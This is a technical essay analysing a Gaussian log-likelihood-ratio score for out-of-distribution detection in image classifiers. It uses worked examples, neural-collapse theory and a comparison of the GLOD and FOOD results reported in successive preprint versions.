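An inverse covariance is also called a precision. A narrow class has a high precision, so it pulls $m$ towards itself more strongly than a broad class does. Completing the square splits the average squared distance into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not:

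$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}(f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(f-\mu_c)=(f-m)^\top P(f-m)+V$$

$$V=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}(\mu_c-m)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(\mu_c-m)$$

The first part is a squared Mahalanobis distance to $m$ with covariance $P^{-1}$. Putting this into the log-densities and collecting the determinants gives

$$p_{\text{other}}=\log\mathcal{N}(f;m,P^{-1})-\kappa_{\hat c},\qquad \kappa_{\hat c}=\tfrac12\Big[V+\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\log|\Sigma_c|+\log|P|\Big]$$

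The constant $\kappa_{\hat c}$ depends on the input only through the predicted class, which determines the set of other classes. It is zero if the other classes all have the same Gaussian, and it grows as their Gaussians move apart or differ more in shape.

Suppose there is one feature and two other classes, one with mean 0 and variance 1, the other with mean 6 and variance 4. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so $P=0.625$, and the combined Gaussian has mean $m=0.75/0.625=1.2$ and variance $1/P=1.6$. The constant is 1.912. At $f=2$ the two classes' log-densities are −2.919 and −3.612, which average −3.266. The combined Gaussian's log-density there is −1.354, and subtracting the constant also gives −3.266. The mixture of the same two classes has a mean of 3 and a variance of 11.5, so it covers both clusters, while the combined Gaussian is narrower than the broader class and sits near the narrow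 one.

The score now takes the form of an ordinary likelihood ratio plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{LLR}=\log\frac{\mathcal{N}(f;\mu_{\hat c},\Sigma_{\hat c})}{\mathcal{N}(f;m,P^{-1})}+\kappa_{\hat c}$$

Among inputs with the same predicted class, comparing the LLR with a threshold $\lambda$ is the same as comparing the log-ratio with $\lambda-\kappa_{\hat c}$. This comparison is therefore a likelihood-ratio test, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma it is the best possible test if the OOD inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(m,P^{-1})$. For an image that a CIFAR-10 network labels a truck, the alternative is a single Gaussian somewhere among the other nine classes, possibly where no training image lies. The test is useful to the extent that real OOD inputs also have higher likelihood under that Gaussian than trucks do.

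Thresholds are not strictly comparable across predicted classes, because $\kappa_{\hat c}$ changes. Suppose three classes lie on a line, with means −10, 0 and 10 and a variance of 1. For the middle class, the other two combine into a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, identical to the middle class. The log-ratio is therefore zero for every input, so the LLR equals $\kappa=50$ everywhere between −5 and 5.

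For the class at 10, the combined Gaussian has its mean at −5, the constant is 12.5, and the LLR is $15f-25$, which equals 125 at the class mean and 50 at the boundary with the middle class. A threshold above 50 therefore rejects every input that the network assigns to the middle class, and a threshold of 50 or below rejects nothing. A separate threshold for each predicted class would be fairer to the middle class, but it still could not separate a typical member of that class from an input halfway to the next class.

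### With a tied covariance, a gap between logits

If all classes share one covariance $\Sigma$, then $P=\Sigma^{-1}$ and $m$ is the plain average of the other class means. The determinants cancel. With $D_c$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$, what remains is half the difference between the mean squared distance to the other classes and the squared distance to the predicted one:

$$\mathrm{LLR}=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}D_c-D_{\hat c}\Big)$$

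Every $D_c$ contains the same quadratic term, $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$, so the subtraction removes it:

$$\mathrm{LLR}=(\mu_{\hat c}-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}f-\tfrac12\Big(\mu_{\hat c}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_{\hat c}-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c\Big)$$

So for a given predicted class, the score is linear in the features. The same cancellation turns Gaussian classes into a softmax layer. If the classes are equally common, the LLR is exactly the Gaussian model's top logit minus the mean of its other logits.

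Without the squared term, the LLR is insensitive to the same feature changes as ordinary logits. With ten classes and 512 features, an input's feature vector can move in at least 503 dimensions without changing the score.

In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) apply the same form, without Gaussians, to the ordinary logits of a trained network and call it LogitGap. They noticed that ID inputs tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than OOD inputs. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, LogitGap's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets was 34.91%, against 37.17% for maximum softmax probability and 48.23% for the top logit alone. The average AUROCs were much closer, at 90.62%, 89.83% and 89.90% respectively.

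These figures support comparing the top logit with the others, but perhaps not with the average of all the others. Like Cao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues keep only the highest logits, because the lowest ones overlap heavily between ID and OOD inputs and add noise. They tested different cut-offs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a hundred ImageNet classes. Results were fairly stable when they kept between 20% and 50% of the logits, and worse when they kept very few or nearly all. Their default of 20% would leave two of the ten logits on CIFAR-10, and the score would be the gap between them.

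Choosing the cut-off for a particular network requires up to 100 ID images and simulated OOD inputs, which are made by interpolating between features and adding noise. The top logit is the same whatever the cut-off, so the chosen cut-off is the one that makes the average of the remaining retained logits highest for simulated OOD inputs relative to ID inputs.

Liang and colleagues also present a theorem that LogitGap has an error rate no higher than softmax confidence once the softmax temperature exceeds $2(C-1)$. This cannot hold in general when both thresholds keep the same share of ID inputs, because if two scores rank some pair of inputs differently, one can construct ID and OOD data on which either score does better. The two rankings also converge as the temperature rises, so any advantage disappears in the limit. The measured results are therefore better evidence of how the scores compare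 than the theorem is.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) drops the assumption that the other logits should always count against an input. It sorts the logits, standardises each rank by its mean and standard deviation on the training data, and then adds the top one to an average of selected lower-ranked ones, each with its own plus or minus sign. It uses artificial OOD data to choose which ranks to include. If every sign were negative, the result would resemble the LLR, but a sign can also be positive, in which case a high logit at that rank counts as evidence that the input is ID.

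### A worked example with three classes

Consider three features and three equally common classes with the identity matrix as their covariance and means at

$$\mu_1=(4,0,0),\qquad \mu_2=(-2,2\sqrt3,0),\qquad \mu_3=(-2,-2\sqrt3,0)$$

The means form an equilateral triangle around the origin, and the third feature carries no information about the class. For inputs assigned to the first class, the average of the other two means is $m=(-2,0,0)$, so $\mu_1-m=(6,0,0)$. The constant is zero because all three means are equally far from the origin, so the LLR is six times the first feature.

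If the inputs really follow these Gaussians, the first feature of a class-one input has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and it exceeds 2.36 in 95% of cases. An LLR threshold of about 14.1 therefore keeps 95% of ID inputs. For the squared distance to the nearest class, the corresponding limit is about 7.8. The two scores then treat four inputs as follows:

| Features | Squared distance to nearest class | Mean squared distance to the other two | LLR | LLR's decision | Distance's decision |
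|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 48 | 24 | Accept | Accept |
| (0, 0, 0) | 16 | 16 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| (12, 0, 0) | 64 | 208 | 72 | Accept | Reject |
| (4, 0, 8) | 64 | 112 | 24 | Accept | Reject |

Both scores flag the origin, which is equally far from all three classes. They disagree about the last two inputs, each eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The input at (12, 0, 0) is farther out than the first class mean. This increases its squared distance to that class, but increases its squared distances to the other classes more, so its LLR is three times that of a perfectly typical member. The input at (4, 0, 8) is displaced along the uninformative feature, which adds 64 to every squared distance and doesn't change the LLR.

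At this threshold, the LLR rejects only inputs inside a triangular column around the third axis. The column has one flat side facing each class and extends infinitely in both directions along the axis. The LLR accepts all inputs outside the column as ID, however far away they are. The distance score instead accepts only inputs inside three balls around the class means.

Because the ratio uses a geometric mean, an input can score as high as a class mean even when the Gaussian model cannot choose between two classes. The point $(4,4\sqrt3,0)$ has a squared distance of 48 to each of the first two classes and 144 to the third. Its LLR is $\tfrac12(96-48)=24$, where 96 is the average of 48 and 144. A ratio against the mixture of the other classes would be only 0.69, and Cao and colleagues' variant with $k=1$ would give exactly zero, so either would flag this input. Neither would flag (12, 0, 0)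 or (4, 0, 8), because the second-nearest class to each is as far away as the other classes are on average.

FOOD's Gaussian layer has a separate diagonal covariance for each class, so the squared terms do not cancel completely. For a feature $j$ with variance $\sigma_{c,j}^2$ in class $c$, the LLR retains the term

$$\tfrac12 f_j^2\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}\frac{1}{\sigma_{c,j}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{\hat c,j}^2}\Big)$$

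Its sign depends on whether the predicted class is narrower or broader than the others along that feature. Suppose the first class keeps a variance of 1 along the third feature and the other two classes have a variance of 2. The LLR at (4, 0, 8) then falls from 24 to 8.3, while a class-one input at its mean still scores about 24. If instead the first class has a variance of 2 and the others have 1, the LLR at (4, 0, 8) rises to 39.7. With class-specific variances, an input far from every class can therefore score lower or higher than a typical one.

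## When does the ratio separate known from unknown inputs?

The log-likelihood ratio works when ID features lie near one class mean and OOD features lie about equally far from all the class means. Ordinary training tends to produce the first condition. The second depends on the OOD inputs, so training on ID data alone cannot guarantee it.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how a network's penultimate features change when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. They trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven image datasets, and named the pattern they found neural collapse.

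As training continues, the features of each class cluster more tightly around their mean, until the spread within a class is negligible compared with the distances between classes. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles. The last layer's weight vectors become proportional to these centred means, and the network comes to predict the class whose mean is nearest to the input's features.

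With equal lengths and angles, three class means form an equilateral triangle, as in the earlier three-class example, and four form a regular tetrahedron. For $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between two centred means is $-1/(C-1)$, which gives 120° for three classes, 96.4° for ten and 90.1° for a thousand. No other arrangement keeps all the means this far apart.

Papyan and colleagues also explained why a classifier would end up with equally spaced class means. They modelled the features as a class mean plus Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, limited the means to a length of one, and looked for the arrangement with the fewest classification errors as the noise vanishes. The error rate falls roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, where $\beta$ depends on the arrangement. The largest possible $\beta$ is $C/(4(C-1))$, or 0.278 for ten classes, and only equally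 spaced means reach it.

Real networks depart from this picture in two ways that affect detection. First, spacing $C$ classes equally requires at least $C-1$ features, and some networks have fewer. *MahaVar* notes that ViT-B, a common image transformer, has only 768 features, too few to space the thousand ImageNet classes equally.

The other departure is that test features cluster less tightly around their own class means than training features do. Papyan and colleagues measured the tightening on training images, but a detector is used on new ones. Their DenseNet for CIFAR-100 classified only 76.6% of test images correctly at the end of training, which would be impossible if test features were as tightly clustered. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not extend to test data for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.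 In several of its settings, more collapse on the training data went with worse test performance. A useful idealisation therefore keeps the class means equally spaced but gives each class some spread.

### How far apart the classes must be

Suppose the $C$ class means are equally spaced at a distance $R$ from their centre, and put the origin at that centre. All classes share the identity matrix as their covariance, so $R$ is in units of the spread within a class. The means sum to zero, so the average of the other classes' means is $m=-\mu_{\hat c}/(C-1)$. With a tied covariance the LLR is linear in the features, and the constant vanishes because all the means have the same length:

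$$\mathrm{LLR}=(\mu_{\hat c}-m)^\top f=\frac{C}{C-1}\,\mu_{\hat c}^\top f$$

The score is proportional to the projection of the features onto the direction of the predicted class's mean. For an ID input, this projection is $R$ plus a standard normal error, so it exceeds $R-1.645$ in 95% of cases, and this value is the threshold.

Now let the OOD features scatter around the centre with the same unit spread. Their projection on any one class direction is standard normal, with no $R$ added. But the network predicts the class with the largest projection, so an OOD input gets $C$ chances to pass. Each chance succeeds with probability $1-\Phi(R-1.645)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Adding up the chances and setting the total to 5% gives

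$$R = 1.645+\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{0.05}{C}\right)$$

| Classes | Allowed chance per class | Threshold on the projection | $R$ needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.58 | 4.22 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 4.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.89 | 5.54 |

The sum slightly overstates the error because it counts an OOD input twice if it is accepted for two classes. The true FPR95 at these distances is between 4.8% and 5%. The calculation also approximates by using each ID input's projection on its own class, although a few inputs project further onto another class. Using the larger projection for those inputs raises the share of accepted ID inputs from 95% to at most about 95.2%. Neither correction changes $R$ noticeably.

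The number of classes has little effect on the required distance. Going from ten classes to a thousand gives an OOD input a hundred times as many chances to resemble a known class, but adds only 1.3 to the distance because the tail of a Gaussian falls steeply.

By cancelling the squared term, the ratio also removes noise from directions that carry no information about the class. With ten classes and 512 features, there are 503 such directions, and noise in all of them enters the squared distance to the nearest mean. In this calculation, that squared distance has a standard deviation of about 32 among ID inputs, but its average is only about 4 higher for the OOD inputs at $R=4.22$. At a threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs, the distance score would accept about 94% of these OOD inputs, and the LLR only 5%.

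The required $R$ depends on where the OOD features lie and how widely they spread. If they scatter around the centre with a spread of $s$ instead of one, the formula becomes $R=1.645+s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-0.05/C)$. For ten classes, doubling the spread raises the required $R$ from 4.22 to 6.80. If the features keep unit spread but gather halfway between the centre and one class mean, the required $R$ is 6.58. If they gather at a class mean, the detector accepts 95% of them however large $R$ is.

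The required $R$ also depends on the shape of the distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) plots penultimate features for several ImageNet networks. For a ViT-B, both ID and OOD features look roughly Gaussian. For a ResNet-50, the ID features resemble the positive half of a Gaussian, but the OOD features resemble that of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. If the OOD projections followed a Laplace distribution with the same variance, the required $R$ would rise to 4.90 for ten classes and 8.16 for a thousand. The true effect is probably smaller, because a projection sums hundreds of features and such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

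The assumptions also partly conflict. Neural collapse makes the ordinary distances between class means equal, but the Gaussians use distances scaled by the spread of the features. If the classes spread more in some directions than in others, the means are generally no longer equally spaced after this scaling. The table is therefore a guide to what the ratio requires, but it doesn't predict how any particular network will behave.

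### Where the features of unknown inputs fall

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) make the best-developed case that OOD features fall near the centre. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of ImageNet objects. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data.

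The more easily it could do so, the closer the networks' outputs came to a constant, which was roughly the best output a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. If all classes are equally common, the logits are then all equal, and an LLR with tied covariance is zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the features. In a trained network, the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of training inputs lie largely along them. Features of shifted inputs lie less along these directions, so each weight matrix shrinks them more. The shrinkage accumulates across layers until the fixed biases dominate the output. They found both the misalignment and the shrinkage in the later layers of digit and CIFAR-10 networks, with or without normalisation layers, and of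 a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

However, most of these shifts change the appearance of familiar classes, as when noise is added to a photograph of a car. Results for inputs from outside the training classes mostly support the same conclusion. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) observed that OOD features concentrate around a single point and used the distance from that point as a score. *DAVIS* (2026) compared activations averaged over whole test sets and found that their mean, standard deviation and maximum were higher for ID images in most feature dimensions.

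A point with small features is not necessarily near the centre of the class means. Many networks have only non-negative features, so the class means and their centre lie some distance from the origin. The LLR at the origin is still low if moving from the centre to the origin favours no class. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this is roughly true of ordinary softmax networks, because the outputs they computed with the input signal removed were close to the constant prediction. Nobody appears to have checked this for a fine-tuned Gaussian layer, whose means and variances can change.

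The distance score can fail when OOD inputs have small features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scaled down the features of OOD images and found that the false positive rate of the nearest-class distance rose. At half the original length, all the OOD images passed as ID. In the equally spaced case, halving the features halves the LLR, so the same change would make these inputs easier to reject. But the paper also found that the assumptions behind detectors based on feature length do not hold for every network, so OOD inputs tend to have small features but do not always.

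Some OOD inputs have features close to those of an ID class, which makes them hard for the ratio to separate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on a subset of the CIFAR-10 classes and used a class outside that subset as OOD. The OOD class's features overlapped heavily with those of an ID class, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. The paper also tested a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and found OOD classes with low Mahalanobis distances to its training data.

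When OOD features gather at a class mean, neither the LLR nor any other score computed from the same features can separate the OOD inputs from that class, to the extent that the two groups coincide. The network has learned only what helps to tell its training classes apart, which may not include what distinguishes a new class from them. Near-OOD inputs are most prone to this problem because, by definition, they share many features with the training classes.

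### Confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the idea that unfamiliar inputs end up near the centre. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 100%.

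The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A ray from the origin can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one. There each logit changes linearly with the scale $\alpha$ of the input, and the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same slope in such a region.

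The argument also applies to the LLR because the penultimate features, too, grow in proportion to $\alpha$ once the line has entered its last region. With a tied covariance, the LLR is linear in the features, so it normally grows in proportion to $\alpha$ as well. With class-specific covariances, it can grow with the square of $\alpha$. Softmax confidence cannot exceed one, but the LLR can exceed its highest value on the training inputs by any amount.

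Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of uniform random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images are invalid because they have pixel values above the maximum. But when they cut those values back to the maximum, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, this leaves almost nine tenths of the pixel values at their maximum, so the images are mostly bright with darker speckles. A badly overexposed camera might produce similar images.

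Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of limited size, while Hein and colleagues' theorem lets the size grow without limit. On ordinary images, Hein and colleagues' own measurements agree with the tendency towards the centre. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on CIFAR-10 test photographs, 80.0% on house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100. Natural images from other datasets therefore usually produce weaker responses than familiar ones, but this pattern has only been observed on the images people have tried, and the network itself does not guarantee it.

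Changing the network can prevent high confidence far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that, in a ReLU network, this class dominates the original ones as an input moves away from the training data. The LLR has no such class. It compares the predicted class only with the other known classes, whose likelihoods fall at least as fast as that of the predicted class.

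### Too far out, or off to the side

As the three-class example showed, the ratio accepts features far beyond a class mean in that mean's own direction, and even scores them above typical members of the class. Such inputs occur without deliberate scaling. Kang and colleagues found an exception to their pattern in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs shrank its internal features, but impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, enlarged them. The network also estimated higher ages for the noisier faces, and they suspected that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This network predicted a number, not a class, but in a classifier too, a corruption that happens to resemble a learned pattern can strengthen the response to that pattern. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*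 (2022), whose score relies on ID images having longer feature vectors, similarly cautions that unrecognisable images can also activate a network's filters.

An upper limit on the LLR as well as a lower one would catch inputs that lie too far out. It would miss inputs displaced at right angles to all the differences between class means, because with a tied covariance such a shift leaves the LLR unchanged.

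Those directions hold useful information. *MahaVar* scaled all feature vectors to the same length and measured how much of each lies in the span of the class means. The average share was larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes. The LLR reflects part of this difference, because a vector of fixed length with more of itself outside the span has less inside it, which tends to lower the score. The LLR misses only displacement outside the span that is added to a normal class signal, as when a new kind of camera changes the features of a truck photograph in a way unrelated to the class.

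*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) examines networks whose training images all come from one narrow domain. The ID features of these networks vary in very few directions, and the paper's theorem applies when OOD inputs differ from ID inputs mainly in the remaining directions. The theorem bounds how much the distributions of nearest-neighbour distances for ID and OOD inputs can differ, and the bound is close to zero when there is little variation in those remaining directions. The paper argues that the Mahalanobis distance also fails in this case, but leaves open whether another kind of score could detect the difference. The LLR is at a greater disadvantage than either distance because, when the covariance is tied, it removes these directions entirely rather than giving them little weight.

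Keeping every direction doesn't solve this, as the example with 512 features showed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* calls this the problem of irrelevant features. In its experiments, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the relative Mahalanobis distance when the directions were chosen using the OOD data. A deployed detector can't choose them this way, because the best directions depend on OOD inputs it hasn't yet received. The LLR in effect fixes the choice of directions in advance by keeping only those that separate the known classes. This works well for OOD inputs with a weak class signal, but poorly for those that have a normal class signal and are abnormal in the other directions.

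### When the widest class wins

With class-specific covariances, the squared terms no longer cancel, and distant inputs get a score that depends on which class is widest. One feature and two classes are enough to show the effect. Let the first class have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and the second a mean of −2 and a variance of 1. With only two classes, the LLR is simply the difference between the two log-densities:

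| Feature | Log-density, wide class at 2 | Log-density, narrow class at −2 | Predicted class | LLR |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 2 | −1.6 | −8.9 | Wide | 7.3 |
| −2 | −3.6 | −0.9 | Narrow | 2.7 |
| −8 | −14.1 | −18.9 | Wide | 4.8 |
| −20 | −62.1 | −162.9 | Wide | 100.8 |

The input at −20 is 18 standard deviations from the narrow class and 11 from the wide one, so it belongs to neither. Yet its LLR is almost fourteen times that of a typical member of the wide class.

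The network predicts the narrow class only for features between −6.33 and −0.34, where the LLR never exceeds 3.36. The input at −8 scores higher than this, even though it is six standard deviations from the narrow class and five from the wide one. A threshold high enough to reject that input would also reject every input predicted as the narrow class.

A large density ratio is misleading here because it shows only that one class explains the input much better than the other. At −20, the density under the wide class is $e^{100.8}$ times that under the narrow class, but is itself only about $e^{-62.1}$. The log-likelihood, which Amit and colleagues used on its own in GIM, would easily reject this input.

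With many features, the outcome depends on the direction. Suppose an input moves away from the class means along a unit vector $v$. At a distance $t$, its squared distance to class $c$ is close to $t^2\,v^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}v$, so the class with the smallest $v^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}v$ eventually wins. That is the class that tolerates movement along $v$ best. Since the average of the other classes is larger, the LLR grows towards

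$$\tfrac12 t^2\Big(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq\hat c}v^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}v-v^\top\Sigma_{\hat c}^{-1}v\Big)$$

The bracket is positive unless all the classes are equally wide along $v$. Class-specific covariances, which FOOD uses, therefore make the ratio sensitive to directions that a tied covariance ignores, but far enough out the score rises with distance when it should fall. At moderate distances the score can still fall if the predicted class is narrower than the others along $v$. It then starts to rise only after the input has crossed into the region of a wider class.

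How often real inputs reach such distances has to be measured. If OOD features are mostly smaller than ID features, the tails seldom matter. The failure is most likely where the estimated variances are much too small, because an ordinary deviation then counts as many standard deviations.

### Confusion and novelty

A low LLR does not always mean that an input is new. It can also mean that the input resembles several known classes, as a photograph of a small dog might resemble both the dogs and the cats in CIFAR-10. In the equally spaced case, consider features at the average of $k$ class means. Their LLR, as a fraction of the LLR at a class mean, is

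$$\frac{C-k}{k(C-1)}$$

For ten classes, the point halfway between two class means gets 44% of the full score, and the average of three class means gets 26%. At $R=4.22$ the threshold is 61% of the full score, so the detector rejects both. The average of all the class means ($k=C$) is the centre, where the score is zero. An input that resembles every class equally can therefore have the same features as one that resembles none, and the LLR cannot distinguish them.

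The density of the predicted class separates only some of these cases. In the same example, the point halfway between two class means is 3.1 standard deviations from each, while the centre is 4.2 from all ten. With hundreds of irrelevant features adding noise to the distances, that difference is hard to detect.

Ambiguous inputs can also score high. In the three-class example, a point equally far from two classes scored as high as a class mean. The LLR is therefore an imperfect measure of confusion as well as novelty.

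Whether the mixture is harmful depends on what the detector is for. If it is used to decide when to trust the classifier's answer, rejecting ambiguous ID inputs makes sense, because the classifier often gets them wrong. If it is used to trigger a search for new classes, such as uncatalogued bacteria, every ambiguous ID input it rejects is a false alarm. Benchmarks for OOD detection likewise normally count a rejected ID input as an error, even if the classifier mislabelled it.

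In this model, frequent confusion among the known classes also prevents good detection, even if every OOD input falls around the centre, as the ratio requires. Suppose there are 100 equally spaced classes and $R$ is 3.3 instead of the required 4.94. If we treat the projections as independent, the classifier is right about 78% of the time, close to the accuracy of Papyan and colleagues' DenseNet on CIFAR-100. The threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs also accepts about 70% of OOD inputs scattered around the centre.

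The same ambiguity affects the artificial OOD images that FOOD uses to train its final detector. Amit and colleagues estimate the boundary of the ID data as the LLR that 95% of ID images exceed. They then alter held-out ID images in steps that lower the LLR, until the images cross this boundary. But the ID images already below it may be hard to classify. In the equally spaced case, the most direct way to lower the LLR is to move the features from the class mean towards the centre. The altered images then represent only inputs with a weak class signal, not inputs whose features lie too far out or off to the side.

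## How well did the ratio work in its authors' tests?

Amit and colleagues reported near-perfect results for the ratio in the August 2020 version of their preprint and much weaker ones in the February 2021 version, although the score and most of the test datasets were the same. In the later version, the ratio is only one component of a larger detector, FOOD, so its contribution has to be separated from that of the other components.

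### Near-perfect detection in August 2020

The August version, GLOD, used the ratio alone. Amit and colleagues trained five instances of a ResNet-34 with a Gaussian layer. They took three datasets in turn as the ID data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN. The OOD images came from SVHN or CIFAR-10, from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes. Besides TNR95, they used a stricter measure, TNR99, which is the share of OOD inputs rejected when the threshold keeps 99% of ID inputs. The results, in percent, were:

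| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Softmax, TNR95 | Mahalanobis, TNR95 | Ratio, TNR95 | Mahalanobis, TNR99 | Ratio, TNR99 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 19.4 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 32.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 75.6 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 32.8 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 73.7 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 54.0 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 62.5 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
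| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 74.3 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 63.5 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 49.3 | 99.8 |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 63.9 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 | 99.8 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 60.7 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 78.3 | 99.9 |

The ratio also beat methods that train on real outliers. One of these, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to give low confidence on a collected set of outliers. It did well for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, but for the CIFAR-100 networks it rejected only 20.5% to 35.5% of OOD images.

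Perfect detection with CIFAR-100 is surprising because classifiers often confuse its hundred classes. If the classes are equally spaced and OOD features scatter around the centre, as assumed earlier, a TNR95 that rounds to 100.0% requires class means about 6.1 standard deviations from the centre. At that distance, the classifier would mislabel fewer than one ID image in a thousand, but real CIFAR-100 networks typically mislabel about one in four, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.3 standard deviations. The ratio could still reach 100.0% on both measures at that shorter distance, but only if the OOD features scattered less than half as widely as the features of a single class.

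The perfect score on Tiny ImageNet is also odd because that dataset contains cats, dogs and cars, which are CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that rejects every Tiny ImageNet image rejects these too, so it must be responding to something other than unfamiliar classes. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls it impractical to ask any detector to tell CIFAR cars from ImageNet cars.

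Some of GLOD's numbers are also inconsistent. The better variant in the separate test of projected gradient descent reached a TNR95 of 91.1% for a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, while the main results give 100.0% for the same pair. Different training settings might explain the difference. The softmax baseline for an SVHN network tested on Tiny ImageNet is 79.0% in one table and 63.9% in another, which suggests an error in at least one table.

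### The same ratio in February 2021

The February version includes results for the ratio without FOOD's other components. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, TNR95 in percent was:

| OOD dataset | Softmax | Ratio alone | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVHN | 19.5 | 56.7 | 37.2 |
| LSUN | 25.8 | 34.7 | 8.9 |
| iSUN | 26.0 | 29.4 | 3.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.5 | 28.6 | 1.1 |

iSUN is another collection of scenes. The ratio still beats softmax on all four datasets, but the only large gain is on house numbers. On the other three it accepts about two thirds or more of the OOD images. The gain of 1.1 points on Tiny ImageNet is too small to mean much. With 10,000 test images, each percentage has a sampling error of about half a point, and retraining the network adds further variation.

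The softmax results changed far less between versions than the ratio results did. On house numbers, softmax went from 19.4% to 19.5%, while the ratio fell from 100.0% to 56.7%. On LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, softmax lost 7.0 and 4.5 points, while the ratio lost 65.3 and 71.4. Harder test images would probably have lowered the softmax results much more, so the ratio more likely fell because of the Gaussian networks or how Amit and colleagues evaluated them.

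The February results are also closer to the idealised model's predictions. At the realistic distance of 3.3, the model gives a TNR95 of roughly 30%, and the measured values for the three datasets other than SVHN are 28.6%, 29.4% and 34.7%. Some of this agreement is probably luck, because the model assumes clusters of the same round shape, while FOOD's Gaussians have different variances for every class. But it suggests that nothing unusual is needed to explain the lower scores, whereas the perfect scores require OOD features to gather very tightly around the centre.

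### What changed between the versions

Amit and colleagues posted the first version on 16 August 2020, revised it on 21 August and 6 October, and posted the fourth version on 23 February 2021. Their comment on the change was only "Updated version". They published the conference paper in July 2021 with the same title and abstract as the fourth version.

The code does not come with an explanation either. Amit, Levy and colleagues released it on a page that describes only FOOD, although the suggested citation there still has GLOD's title. The page also includes the trained models from the paper's evaluation, so other researchers could check the later results directly.

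GLOD and FOOD have two known differences in training. GLOD's loss included a covariance penalty that FOOD omits, and GLOD networks could start from random weights, whereas FOOD always fine-tunes a trained classifier. Training longer with the Gaussian loss could tighten and separate the clusters further, which would help the ratio.

These differences probably don't explain the whole drop. If the penalty or the longer training had produced perfect detection, Amit and colleagues would have had little reason to give it up and build a more complicated detector. Shorter training is a practical advantage, but it wouldn't justify losing 70 percentage points. The first evaluation may also have contained an error, but nothing they have published settles the question.

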